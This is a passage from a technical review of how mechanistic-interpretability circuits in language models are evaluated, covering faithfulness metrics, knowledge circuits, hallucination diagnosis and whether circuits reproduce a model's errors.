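None of the four circuits from trained models came close to equivalence. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24 percent of prompts, and the other three did so on 10 percent or less. A perfect match would give about half. Even passing the test would leave some doubt, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. For example, a circuit with a faithfulness of 2 on half of its prompts and 0 on the rest would pass.

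A circuit also passes the strict tests of equivalence and independence when they find too little evidence against it, so it is more likely to pass if the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. The induction circuit, the only one from a trained model to pass the independence test, had a dataset of just 40 text sequences.

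The failures of minimality were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness, so many edges in these published circuits apparently contributed nothing to the task.

Ablating a circuit can do more damage than ablating the whole model. This happened on the indirect-object and later-year tasks when signals were replaced with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were set to zero. The likely reason is that a fully corrupted model behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt, while a partly corrupted one mixes two prompts and can end up further from the original answer. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit's quality.

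For sufficiency, they asked whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90 percent of random ones. The size of the random circuits decides how much this means. Suppose that a task depends on just five particular edges. If we draw 329 of GPT-2 medium's 81,000 edges at random, we will get all five about once in a trillion draws. Almost any circuit that does something useful will beat a competitor like that. (Random circuits that have to be connected, like those of Yao and colleagues, face somewhat different odds.)

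A natural remedy is to make the random circuits larger. The indirect-object and later-year circuits still beat random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30 percent. This is a much better result than beating a random circuit of equal size. But if a task needs 100 particular edges, a random 90 percent of the model's edges includes all of them only about 3 times in 100,000, so even this comparison is easier to pass than it sounds.

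### Scoring a whole range of circuit sizes

A further problem is that faithfulness depends on how large a circuit the researcher chooses to keep. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, deals with this by scoring discovery methods over a series of circuits of different sizes. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, its two scores are

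$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(C_k)|\, dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases as a circuit departs from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. Researchers approximate both integrals by measuring circuits of a few sizes and adding up the areas.

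A method whose circuits have faithfulness 0.4, 1.3 and 1.0 at three equally weighted sizes has a CPR of 0.9, and so does a method whose circuits score 0.9 at every size. But the first has a CMD of 0.3 and the second a CMD of 0.1, because the performance of the second method's circuits is closer on average to the full model's.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built around the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. CMD is clearly the better choice for testing whether a model uses a circuit, because CPR gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the model.

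*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. Such components have strong effects, so a good method adds them early, and the small circuits that contain them then have low faithfulness. This is a fair complaint about comparing methods at small circuit sizes, but it isn't a reason to leave those components out of an account of what the model does.

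Researchers were still using CMD in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports it for circuits in Llama 3.1, but notes that the benchmark's graph of heads and MLPs is coarser than the neurons the paper studies elsewhere. According to Wu and Barez, EAP-IG was the most effective method on the benchmark. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG does much worse than ACDC. The models, tasks and circuit sizes differed, but a method can evidently do well over a whole range of sizes and still produce poor small circuits.

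### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and Barez revised CMD so that it could score one circuit on one prompt. Their normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) is

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min(|1 - F|,\, 1).$$

It equals 1 when the circuit matches the model, falls equally for scores too high or too low, and never drops below 0. The marketing examples with faithfulness 2.15 and 1.32 get 0 and 0.68. In the earlier France and Japan example, both prompts get 0, so their errors no longer cancel.

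They used it to look for what they call query circuits, each of which explains a model's answer to a single prompt. To find one, they do the following:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Use EAP-IG to score the importance of every edge, once for the original question and once for each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the chosen size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

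They tested this on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters and 386,713 edges. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 percent of the total, averaged an NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found using edge scores from the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same NDF.

Some of this gain could be luck, since the last step keeps the best of ten attempts on the question being explained. Wu and Barez checked this by taking the best of ten random circuits, which stayed at around 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. That rules out pure luck, but the baseline is again random circuits. In a closer comparison, they added random noise to the original edge scores, or swapped some of the chosen edges for others, and kept the best result. Both variants also found some small, faithful circuits for astronomy questions,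 though paraphrases worked better. So part of the benefit probably comes from having several tries.

A separate experiment suggests that NDF is a meaningful measure. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun, Wu and Barez took the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. They identified gender-related features in each using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts, and switched those features off. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she", initially 0.54 on average, shrank by 0.063 with the highest-NDF circuits and 0.011 with the lowest. The reductions are small, but the high-NDF circuits were consistently better at identifying what influences the model.

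To test necessity, Wu and Barez ran the complements of the query circuits. On the multiple-choice questions, the complements had an NDF of only 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as random circuits, which Wu and Barez take as support for the claim that the query circuits are necessary. This is weak evidence, because the complements did equally badly for every discovery method, including methods whose circuits were unfaithful. Wu and Barez explain that when a circuit and its complement both score low, it just means that neither can reconstruct the behaviour alone. A more informative test would compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing the same number of edges at random, as Shi and colleagues did.

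Query circuits are another example of how the replacement prompt defines the task. To corrupt a question, Wu and Barez removed its content and kept the answer options, so their circuits have to connect the question to an answer. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that a circuit found that way mostly matches labels and has little to do with recalling facts.

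### The tests behind the knowledge circuits

Yao and colleagues' standalone test measured sufficiency with zero ablation. If we use their random circuits' score of zero as a stand-in for the empty circuit's score, we can convert the results to normalised faithfulness. The averages give $0.73 / 0.98 = 0.74$ on the facts used to build the circuits and $0.47 / 0.44 = 1.07$ on held-out facts. The held-out figure is close to 1 only because the gaps between circuit and model nearly cancel across relations.

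The held-out values range across relations from 0.14 for the colour of a fruit's inside to 8.1 for birthplaces, with countries' languages at 4.7. They are undefined for capital cities and antonyms, because the model scored zero on both. Applying the NDF formula to each of the other 12 relations gives an average of about 0.54. None of these figures is precise, given the doubts about the model's held-out scores.

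They did not test necessity for whole circuits. Their closest test removed one mover head or one relation head in the France example, which shows only that single components matter for one prompt. They also did not test completeness as Wang and colleagues define it. ACDC's threshold partly tests minimality, since every surviving edge mattered when the algorithm reached it. But an edge may no longer matter in the finished circuit, because ACDC works backwards from the output and can keep an edge from a head, then delete most of that head's inputs.

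Repeating the standalone test with values from prompts about other countries would show how much of each circuit's score comes from recalling the particular country. Even a good result would not show whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. The missing necessity test would take little compute, since it only requires setting a few hundred edges to zero and running GPT-2 medium on the same prompts again. The result would need some care to interpret because later components might make up for the loss. A large drop in performance would be stronger evidence of necessity if removing another relation's circuit caused a smaller drop.

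## Hallucination as a test of the circuit

If a model recalls facts through a knowledge circuit, a failed recall should show up as a fault in that circuit. Yao and colleagues applied this reasoning to factual hallucination, meaning a wrong object for a given subject and relation. They reported that the model fails to move the right information to the last position, either because the circuit has no effective mover head or because its mover head extracts the wrong information.

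This reasoning assumes that the circuit causes the mistake. But components outside the circuit might outweigh it, in which case the circuit works normally but doesn't determine the answer. That would count against the claim that the model uses the circuit. Or the model may never have learned the fact, in which case there is nothing to recall and the mistake doesn't mean the circuit failed.

The diagnosis is also broad enough to fit almost any mistake. If a model answers through mover heads and gets the answer wrong, either no mover head carried the right answer or one carried a wrong answer. A stricter test would identify the circuit using facts the model knows, then use that same circuit to predict which step will fail on a new question. Yao and colleagues describe circuits that lack a mover head, which suggests they extracted a circuit for each mistake and then looked for what was wrong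 with it.

### "Ringgit" and "Malaysian"

Yao and colleagues illustrate hallucination with the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", for which the model predicted "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Using the logit lens, they found that both words had built up in the residual stream before layer 15. The mover head L15H10 then extracted "Malaysian". "Ringgit" rose in the ranking again in layers 20 to 22, but not enough to overtake "Malaysian".

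This may not have been a mistake. The currency's full name is the Malaysian ringgit, so "Malaysian" could be the first word of a correct answer. Letting the model write a few more words would settle the question. If it continued with "ringgit", then L15H10 didn't cause an error, and the case reflects the model's phrasing rather than a failure of recall.

Yao and colleagues hypothesize that such cases involve "circuit competition", an idea they credit to an online essay by Junlin Zhang. They describe it only briefly. On our reading, the prompt activates one subgraph that leads to "Ringgit" through the currency relation, and another that leads to "Malaysian" through the link between a country and its adjective. Both subgraphs add to the residual stream, and the answer depends on which of them L15H10 and the later components amplify.

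If two working circuits compete, deleting the edges that serve only "Malaysian" should make the model answer "Ringgit", whereas if the recall circuit is broken, the same deletion should produce some other wrong word. Yao and colleagues don't report such an experiment. If the model did answer "Ringgit", that would complicate their larger argument, because the recall circuit would be only one of the things that determine the model's answer.

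### What would show that the head caused the mistake

To show that L15H10 caused the mistake, a researcher would need four results:

- **The right answer is present upstream.** "Ringgit" should be available to L15H10 before it acts, and more strongly than the currencies of other countries.
- **The head's output differs.** L15H10 should favor "Malaysian" when the model answers wrongly and "Ringgit" when it answers correctly.
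- **Patching repairs the answer.** Copying L15H10's output from a correct run into the faulty run should make the model answer "Ringgit".
- **Other heads don't have the same effect.** Patching control heads, such as others in layer 15 with outputs of similar size, should change little.

Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of "Ringgit" minus the log-probability of "Malaysian". We can then score the repair from patching head $h$ as

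$$R_h = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{wrong}}}{\Delta_{\text{right}} - \Delta_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

Suppose that $\Delta$ is -2 in the faulty run and 2 in the correct one. If patching L15H10 raises it to 1, then $R_h = 3/4$, so the head accounts for three quarters of the difference. If patching a control head raises it only to -1.8, the fault looks specific to L15H10. But if $R_h$ is about 0.7 for each of ten other heads, then the fault isn't specific to L15H10.

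The correct run is hard to get. The model always gives the same top answer to the same prompt, so the researcher has to change the prompt, perhaps by rewording the question or adding a worked example. The model may then use a different mechanism to answer. A prompt about Japan avoids this problem, but the head would then carry "Yen", so the test would be whether the model wrongly answers "Yen" for Malaysia.

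A successful patch can also mislead, which is why the control heads matter. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so patching in almost any head whose output in the correct run points strongly towards "Ringgit" will make "Ringgit" more likely.

Yao and colleagues' evidence covers only the first two results. They observed the right answer upstream and the wrong one in the head's output, through the logit lens and in illustrated cases. They don't report any repairs or how often a mistake involves a missing or misdirected mover head. They had many mistakes to study, since GPT-2 medium had the right answer in its top ten for only 4,721 of the 9,696 factual examples in their dataset.

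### Early-site and late-site failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied where recall fails on a much larger scale in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They examined about 80,000 wrong answers from three models, each with six to seven billion parameters. Their questions had the same form as Yao and colleagues' prompts, and each had a single right answer.

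They started from the account in which early MLPs enrich the subject and later attention heads extract the answer, so recall could fail at either step. In an early-site failure, which they call a knowledge enrichment hallucination, the MLPs don't supply the right answer at the subject's position. In a late-site failure, or answer extraction hallucination, the MLPs supply it but attention fails to pick it out. The Malaysia case would be a late-site failure.

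Yu and colleagues sorted the mistakes by applying the logit lens to the output of every MLP at the subject's last token. They counted a mistake as late-site if the right answer was among the top 1 percent of tokens in at least one layer, and as early-site otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Early-site | Late-site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 49.7% | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
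| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 24.8% | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 26.6% | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The threshold is fairly easy to meet by chance. If a token's rank were random and independent in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would reach the top 1 percent at least once about 27 percent of the time. The real chance rate is probably lower because the layers aren't independent. Still, some failures classified as late-site may be early-site failures in which the right answer ranked highly by luck. Applying the same measure to plausible wrong answers, such as other countries' currencies, would give a better baseline.

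I'm also doubtful about the difference between models.

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many early-site failures because it lacks general knowledge, but GPT-J was slightly more accurate than Pythia. The logit lens may instead work less well on GPT-J's early MLPs.

They found that attention failed to favor the right answer in both kinds of failure, presumably because it can't extract information the MLPs never supplied. So when a mover head produces the wrong output, the cause may be an earlier fault. Yao and colleagues observed that "Ringgit" was present before layer 15, which is evidence against an earlier fault in the Malaysia case, but they would need the same observation for every mistake they attribute to a mover head.

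To test the two kinds of failure, Yu and colleagues then added random noise to the subject's embedding and kept the cases in which it shifted the model's preference from the wrong answer towards the right one. They patched individual MLP and attention outputs between the original and noisy runs. The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject's position for early-site failures, and from upper-layer attention at the last position for late-site failures.

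This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because the same intervention points to different places for the two groups. It also covers many mistakes rather than a few illustrated ones. But the patches replaced the output of a whole attention layer, so they can't single out a mover head.

The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the patch. Its procedure puts values from the original run into the noisy one, which tests whether a component can bring the mistake back, but its explanation describes the reverse, which tests whether a component can repair the mistake. The noisy run is an odd model of successful recall because noise on "Malaysia" might weaken "Malaysian" more than "Ringgit" without helping the model recall anything. "Ringgit" could rank above "Malaysian" while a third word remained the top answer.

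Other differences between the groups suggest that the distinction is real. Noise shifted the preference to the right answer in 55 percent of attempts for late-site failures and 14 percent for early-site ones. In late-site failures, the wrong answer was also more strongly associated with the subject, much as "Malaysian" is with "Malaysia" (1.69 against 0.81, measured by embedding similarity). The table from Yu and colleagues shows slightly higher uncertainty for late-site failures, although they say the models were less certain in early-site ones.

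The researchers also used this explanation to reduce mistakes. They fine-tuned each model on questions it had got wrong, adding an objective that trained MLPs to promote the right answer and attention to rank it above the wrong one. On reworded versions of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-2 then answered 47.6 percent correctly, compared with 41.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Pythia and GPT-J gained about nine percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

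The gains are useful, but they are weak evidence of where the original fault lay. Training changed the models' weights to teach them the right answers, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare their results with applying the same objective to other layers.

### Common facts that hide rare ones

Neither study controlled what the model had learned. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did, in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, using PhantomCircuit, a framework they built to study knowledge overshadowing. In this kind of hallucination, a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares its context. For example, if a village has five bakers and one potter, a model that has learned that people from the village are bakers may call the potter a baker too.

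Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on random tokens arranged in this pattern. Each group of facts had a shared four-token background. Between 5 and 100 different tokens completed the background and led to one common answer, while a single token led to a rare answer. They measured overshadowing as

$$RO = \frac{p(Y_{\text{common}} \mid P_{\text{rare}})}{p(Y_{\text{common}} \mid P_{\text{common}})},$$

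where $P_{\text{rare}}$ and $P_{\text{common}}$ are the two kinds of prompt and $Y_{\text{common}}$ is the common answer. At 1, the model gives the common answer as often for the potter as for the bakers.

In many runs, $RO$ rose to nearly 1 early in training and later fell to 0. Huang and colleagues argue that training concentrates on common facts at first because they account for most of the error. Once the model has learned those, rare facts make up a larger share of the remaining error. Larger models began overshadowing sooner and recovered faster. So did models trained with a higher ratio of common to rare facts, but they also had fewer rare facts to learn because the dataset size was fixed.

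They then built circuits from pairs of prompts that differed only in the token that separates the rare fact from the common ones. Heads that attended strongly to this token dropped out of the circuits as overshadowing grew and appeared as it receded. In one circuit with 400 edges, a head in layer 5 attended to the token and fed that layer's MLP, and the rare answer overtook the common one at the same layer. This resembles Yao and colleagues' missing mover head, but here the researchers could follow the change through training. It is still a correlation, since heads might start attending to the token because the model has learned the rare fact in some other way.

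Their attempted repair is less convincing. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on invented facts and picked some prompts on which it still gave the common answer. For each prompt, they searched for the number of edges at which the circuit most strongly favored the rare answer. The resulting circuit gave the rare answer, and they concluded that it had eliminated the overshadowing.

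But the circuit didn't reproduce the full model's mistake, and the researchers had chosen the circuit's size to favor the right answer. They also report the result on selected prompts rather than as a success rate, and leave a full evaluation to future work. A useful control would be to run the same search for an arbitrary wrong answer. If that search also found a circuit, finding one for the rare answer would be weak evidence of what the model had stored.

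### Whether the model stores the fact at all

During overshadowing, a model may have learned the potter's occupation but failed to produce it, or it may not have learned it yet. Counting wrong answers alone can't distinguish these cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguished them by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in a setting close to its original source. For example, they might give the model a passage about the band Oasis that stops just before the name of the club where it played its first gig. The model either completes the passage or answers a question placed at the end. If $g(q)$ is the share of gradable responses to question $q$ that are correct, the model encodes the fact when $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one of the two tasks.

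Knowing the fact is a stricter requirement, because the model must get $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four questions asked without the passage. These questions cover two phrasings and both directions (band to club and club to band). A fact that is encoded but not known is a recall failure. This category is broader than the mistakes in Yao and colleagues' tests, because it includes facts the model fails to recall in only one direction.

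Gemma3-1B, the smallest model in the study, failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent, but still couldn't directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. It directly recalled only 63.3 percent of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6 percent of the encoded popular ones.

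The result for Gemma3-1B matters most for knowledge circuits because GPT-2 medium is smaller and older than Gemma3-1B. We can't assume the 85 percent figure holds for Yao and colleagues' dataset, which includes many well-known facts about countries. But many of GPT-2's mistakes there could easily concern facts it never stored. Its circuit for a question whose answer is "Ringgit", for example, would then lack an effective mover head because there was no stored answer to move.

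If a patch brings "Ringgit" in from another run, the model may give the right answer even if the original run had no access to it. A successful patch can therefore show where the missing information would have an effect without showing that the model had stored it. Calderon and colleagues' passage test would be a sensible check to run first. We could still mistake a good guess for memory, though they tried to exclude guessable facts.

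The distinction between encoding and recall doesn't correspond exactly to the one between early-site and late-site failures. An early-site failure might mean that the model never stored the fact, or that its MLPs didn't retrieve it for that prompt. Running the passage test on Yu and colleagues' early-site failures would show how many had each cause. A model may also have a separate mechanism for recognizing familiar names, which could affect the answer before recall begins.

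Some evidence suggests that models can recover encoded facts that they fail to recall directly. Models built to reason at length before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of these facts, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps models reach stored facts. However, they measured only the models' answers, so their results can't show which component failed when a model answered directly.

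### When no single component is at fault

Looking for a faulty head assumes that mistakes have a local cause. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt this, though neither tested knowledge circuits.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, examined a set of MLP neurons, fewer than 0.1 percent of the total, whose activity predicts whether a model will hallucinate. They trained classifiers on these neurons in five models with three to eight billion parameters, using questions from six domains. They scored each classifier by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. The average score was 0.783 in the training domain and 0.563 in other domains. One classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

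This suggests that hallucination has no single neural signature. But the domains differed in task as well as subject matter. One task was to classify the sentiment of financial news and another was to spot vulnerable code, so many of the "hallucinations" were errors of judgement rather than recall. The classifiers might transfer better between two recall tasks, such as answering questions about currencies and questions about capitals.

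Vaddi and Vaddi's intervention is more relevant to the Malaysia case. When they set the predictive neurons to zero in three of the models, the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activity had no larger effect. The neurons predicted mistakes but did not control them, at least in such small numbers. Similarly, L15H10's output might reliably contain the wrong answer even if replacing that output would leave the model's prediction unchanged.

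Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found a similar result with a model that operates websites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on each page and counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6 percent were hallucinated. The valid actions are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need stored facts, but it does need to select the right information and carry it to the output.

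The model's activations before it began to write predicted its mistakes reasonably well. Shifting the activations along a direction associated with valid actions fixed 85 percent of the mistakes but made 7 percent of the valid actions invalid. Much of this effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

Interventions on particular components did far worse. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 percent of the mistakes and broke 2.4 percent of the valid actions. Targeting the ten heads with the largest measured causal effects, along with three MLPs, fixed about 4.5 percent of the mistakes. Aghzal and colleagues concluded that the computation was spread across many components. It also varied between examples, because when they corrupted the list, the model could recover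 an action from its own history in half of the valid steps.

Recalling one fact from a short prompt is a simpler task, and Yu and colleagues' layer-level results suggest that its failures may be easier to locate. The kind of error still matters, though. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified a single MLP in the web model, they made it hallucinate a meaningless string of characters, whereas its natural mistakes were sensible requests for things the page didn't have, such as a search box. Someone who damages L15H10's input to reproduce the Malaysia mistake should therefore check that the model answers "Malaysian", not just that it stops answering "Ringgit".

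## Whether a circuit reproduces the model's wrong answers

Yao and colleagues used hallucinations to look for faults inside a circuit. Another way to use a model's mistakes is to run the circuit alone on the questions the model got wrong and see whether it gives the same answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, did this for circuits that complete names, document Python code, answer science questions and subtract. Most circuits reproduced the model's right answers much better than its wrong ones.

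### Correct agreement and error agreement

For each prompt $x$, Zhang and colleagues fix a set of candidate answers and count the one with the highest logit as the choice. Let $\hat{y}_M(x)$ be the model's choice, $\hat{y}_C(x)$ the circuit's choice, and $y(x)$ the right answer. They then measure agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets right and the prompts it gets wrong:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y).$$

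The first is correct agreement, $A_{\text{ok}}$, and the second is error agreement, $A_{\text{err}}$. The gap between them is $\Delta = A_{\text{ok}} - A_{\text{err}}$. Suppose the model answers "Spanish" when asked for Brazil's official language. A circuit agrees with the model only if it also answers "Spanish", so the correct answer, "Portuguese", counts as disagreement, as does a different wrong answer such as "French".

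Measuring agreement separately on the model's right and wrong answers matters because errors can be rare. On 100,000 prompts for the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name only 884 times. A circuit that always gave the right name would match the model on 99.1 percent of prompts but on none of its errors. Under mean ablation, the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand agrees with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2 percent of those it gets wrong, or 98.8 percent of all prompts. An overall score would rank this circuit below the one that is always right, even though it reproduces more of the model's errors.

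### Results on names, code and science questions

Zhang and colleagues compared the manual circuits with circuits found by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The table gives normalised faithfulness ($F$) under mean ablation, and agreement under mean ablation and under replacement with values from another prompt.

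| Task and circuit | $F$, mean | Correct agreement, mean | Error agreement, mean | Correct agreement, other prompt | Error agreement, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Names: ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| Names: EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Names: Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |
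| Code: manual | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Code: ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 56.3% |
| Code: ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% | 59.0% | 42.0% |
| Code: EAP-IG | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

The name task has only two candidates, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name instead. The manual circuit gave the right name on about 85 percent of the model's errors. Its overall accuracy comes to about 99.4 percent, slightly higher than the model's 99.1 percent.

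EAP-IG did best at reproducing wrong names, but its circuit had 6,498 edges, about a fifth of the model's total. The ACDC circuit had 402 and the Edge Pruning circuits fewer than 270. We therefore can't tell from the table whether EAP-IG is a better method or just kept more of the model.

All three automatic methods scored circuits by KL divergence from the model's output, so none of them rewarded a circuit for being right. Their failure here weakens the case for scoring knowledge circuits on the model's behaviour instead of the right answer. One likely reason they failed is that the model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find the circuits. KL divergence can also be small when the top answer changes. If the model splits its probability 51 to 49 in favour of the wrong name and the circuit splits it 49 to 51, the divergence is less than 0.001.

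The results for Python documentation were more mixed. The model chooses among 14 argument names and gets 35 percent of prompts wrong. The EAP-IG circuit had no gap when its replacement values came from another prompt, and a slightly negative one under mean ablation. It reproduced two-thirds of the model's wrong answers, which is far better than chance with 14 candidates, but it also reproduced only two-thirds of the right ones. A small gap is evidence that a circuit matches the model only if both kinds of agreement are high. The manual circuit's gap shrank from 41 points to 8 with values from another prompt, mostly because it reproduced far fewer of the model's right answers.

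Normalised faithfulness predicted error agreement poorly on this task. Under mean ablation, the two circuits with $F$ closest to 1 reproduced the fewest errors, and the circuit with the lowest $F$ reproduced the most. The comparison covers only four circuits, but it shows that choosing a circuit by its average score can mean choosing one that reproduces fewer of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested circuits of many sizes on the science exam questions in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The circuit for the harder questions, with 1 percent of the edges of Gemma 2 (two billion parameters), reproduced 80.3 percent of the model's right answers and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones. The gap persisted at most sizes, although the average distance between circuit and model (the benchmark's CMD) was only 0.05.

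Small circuits don't always do this badly at reproducing a model's errors. Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits with less than 0.04 percent of the edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on judging whether logical expressions were true or false. They reported how often the circuit and model gave the same answer, but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. We can calculate the two rates if every answer was "True" or "False", because the circuit is then right only when it agrees with a right answer from the model or disagrees with a wrong one. With instructions alone, the model was right on 82 percent of prompts, the circuit was right on 79.25 percent, and they agreed on 90 percent. That implies the circuit matched about 92 percent of the model's right answers and about 80 percent of its wrong ones. With worked examples in the prompt, the figures are about 94 and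 69 percent. These gaps are much smaller than the gap on names.

### Rare errors, narrow margins and replacement values

If circuits miss errors because few are used in discovery, giving errors more weight should help. Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC on the name task with errors given half the total weight. Average error agreement under mean ablation rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but correct agreement fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. At the model's usual error rate, that means reproducing about 245 more of its errors and about 7,600 fewer of its right answers per 100,000 prompts. Finding the circuit from 500 different errors and 500 right answers did slightly better, with 44.2 percent error agreement and 91.4 percent correct agreement.

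The rarity of errors also can't explain the gap on science questions. Gemma 2 gave wrong answers to 38 percent of the harder questions used for discovery, so the method had plenty of errors to use.

Another possibility is that when the model is wrong, it scores the wrong name only slightly above the right one, so any small difference between the circuit and the model could reverse the choice. But the same is true when the right name scores only slightly higher. A circuit that was simply a noisy copy of the model should therefore reverse narrowly right and narrowly wrong answers about equally often.

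Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by about the same margin. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors on names. On these pairs, the manual circuit still reproduced 94.9 percent of the right answers and 14.8 percent of the wrong ones under mean ablation. Noise can't produce such a lopsided result, so the circuit must be biased towards the right name. For EAP-IG, the gap between the two rates fell from 57 points to 40, so narrow margins explained part of its failure.

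Margins mattered much more for some science questions. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2 percent of the edges of Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) reproduced 54.9 percent of the errors and 80.0 percent of all right answers, but only 46.7 percent of the right answers matched to the errors by margin. Matching therefore reversed the gap, which suggests that this circuit was bad at close calls in general. For Gemma 2 on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at three circuit sizes. A gap reported without matching margins may therefore reflect a circuit's general imprecision rather than a failure to explain errors.

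Changing the ablation method changed the figures but did not remove the problem on the names task. When Zhang and colleagues used optimal ablation, which learns constant replacement values that bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's, the manual circuit's error agreement fell to 10.0 percent. Replacement values conditioned on the model's errors raised error agreement, but adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name recovered at least as many errors. Every error on this task is a choice of the repeated name, so anything that favors that name will reproduce some errors, whether or not it resembles the model's computation.

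### Extending the name-completion circuit

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find what the manual circuit was missing. The circuit uses each of its 26 heads only at particular positions in the prompt, such as the second mention of the repeated name. There were 3,574 other combinations of head and position they could add. (The MLPs were all active already.)

Zhang and colleagues started from the manual circuit and used gradients to shortlist promising additions. They then ran the circuit with each proposal switched fully on. Their score rewarded matching the model's wrong answers, with penalties for extra nodes and for losing more than half a percentage point of agreement on the model's correct answers. The search selected 63 additions. They then froze the extended circuit and tested it on 26,000 held-out prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

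With the extension, the circuit matched 75.1 percent of the model's wrong answers, up from 14.2 percent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points, to 98.9 percent. It reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers. An overall agreement score would have risen by only about 0.1 points, largely hiding the improvement on errors.

Two controls make this result more convincing. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the model's errors, with a median of 29 percent. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original circuit with a constant bias towards the repeated name, chosen to match the extension's agreement with the model on prompts the model answers correctly, and this reproduced only 20.4 percent of the errors. The added heads therefore help determine which prompts the model gets wrong, which a constant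 bias can't do.

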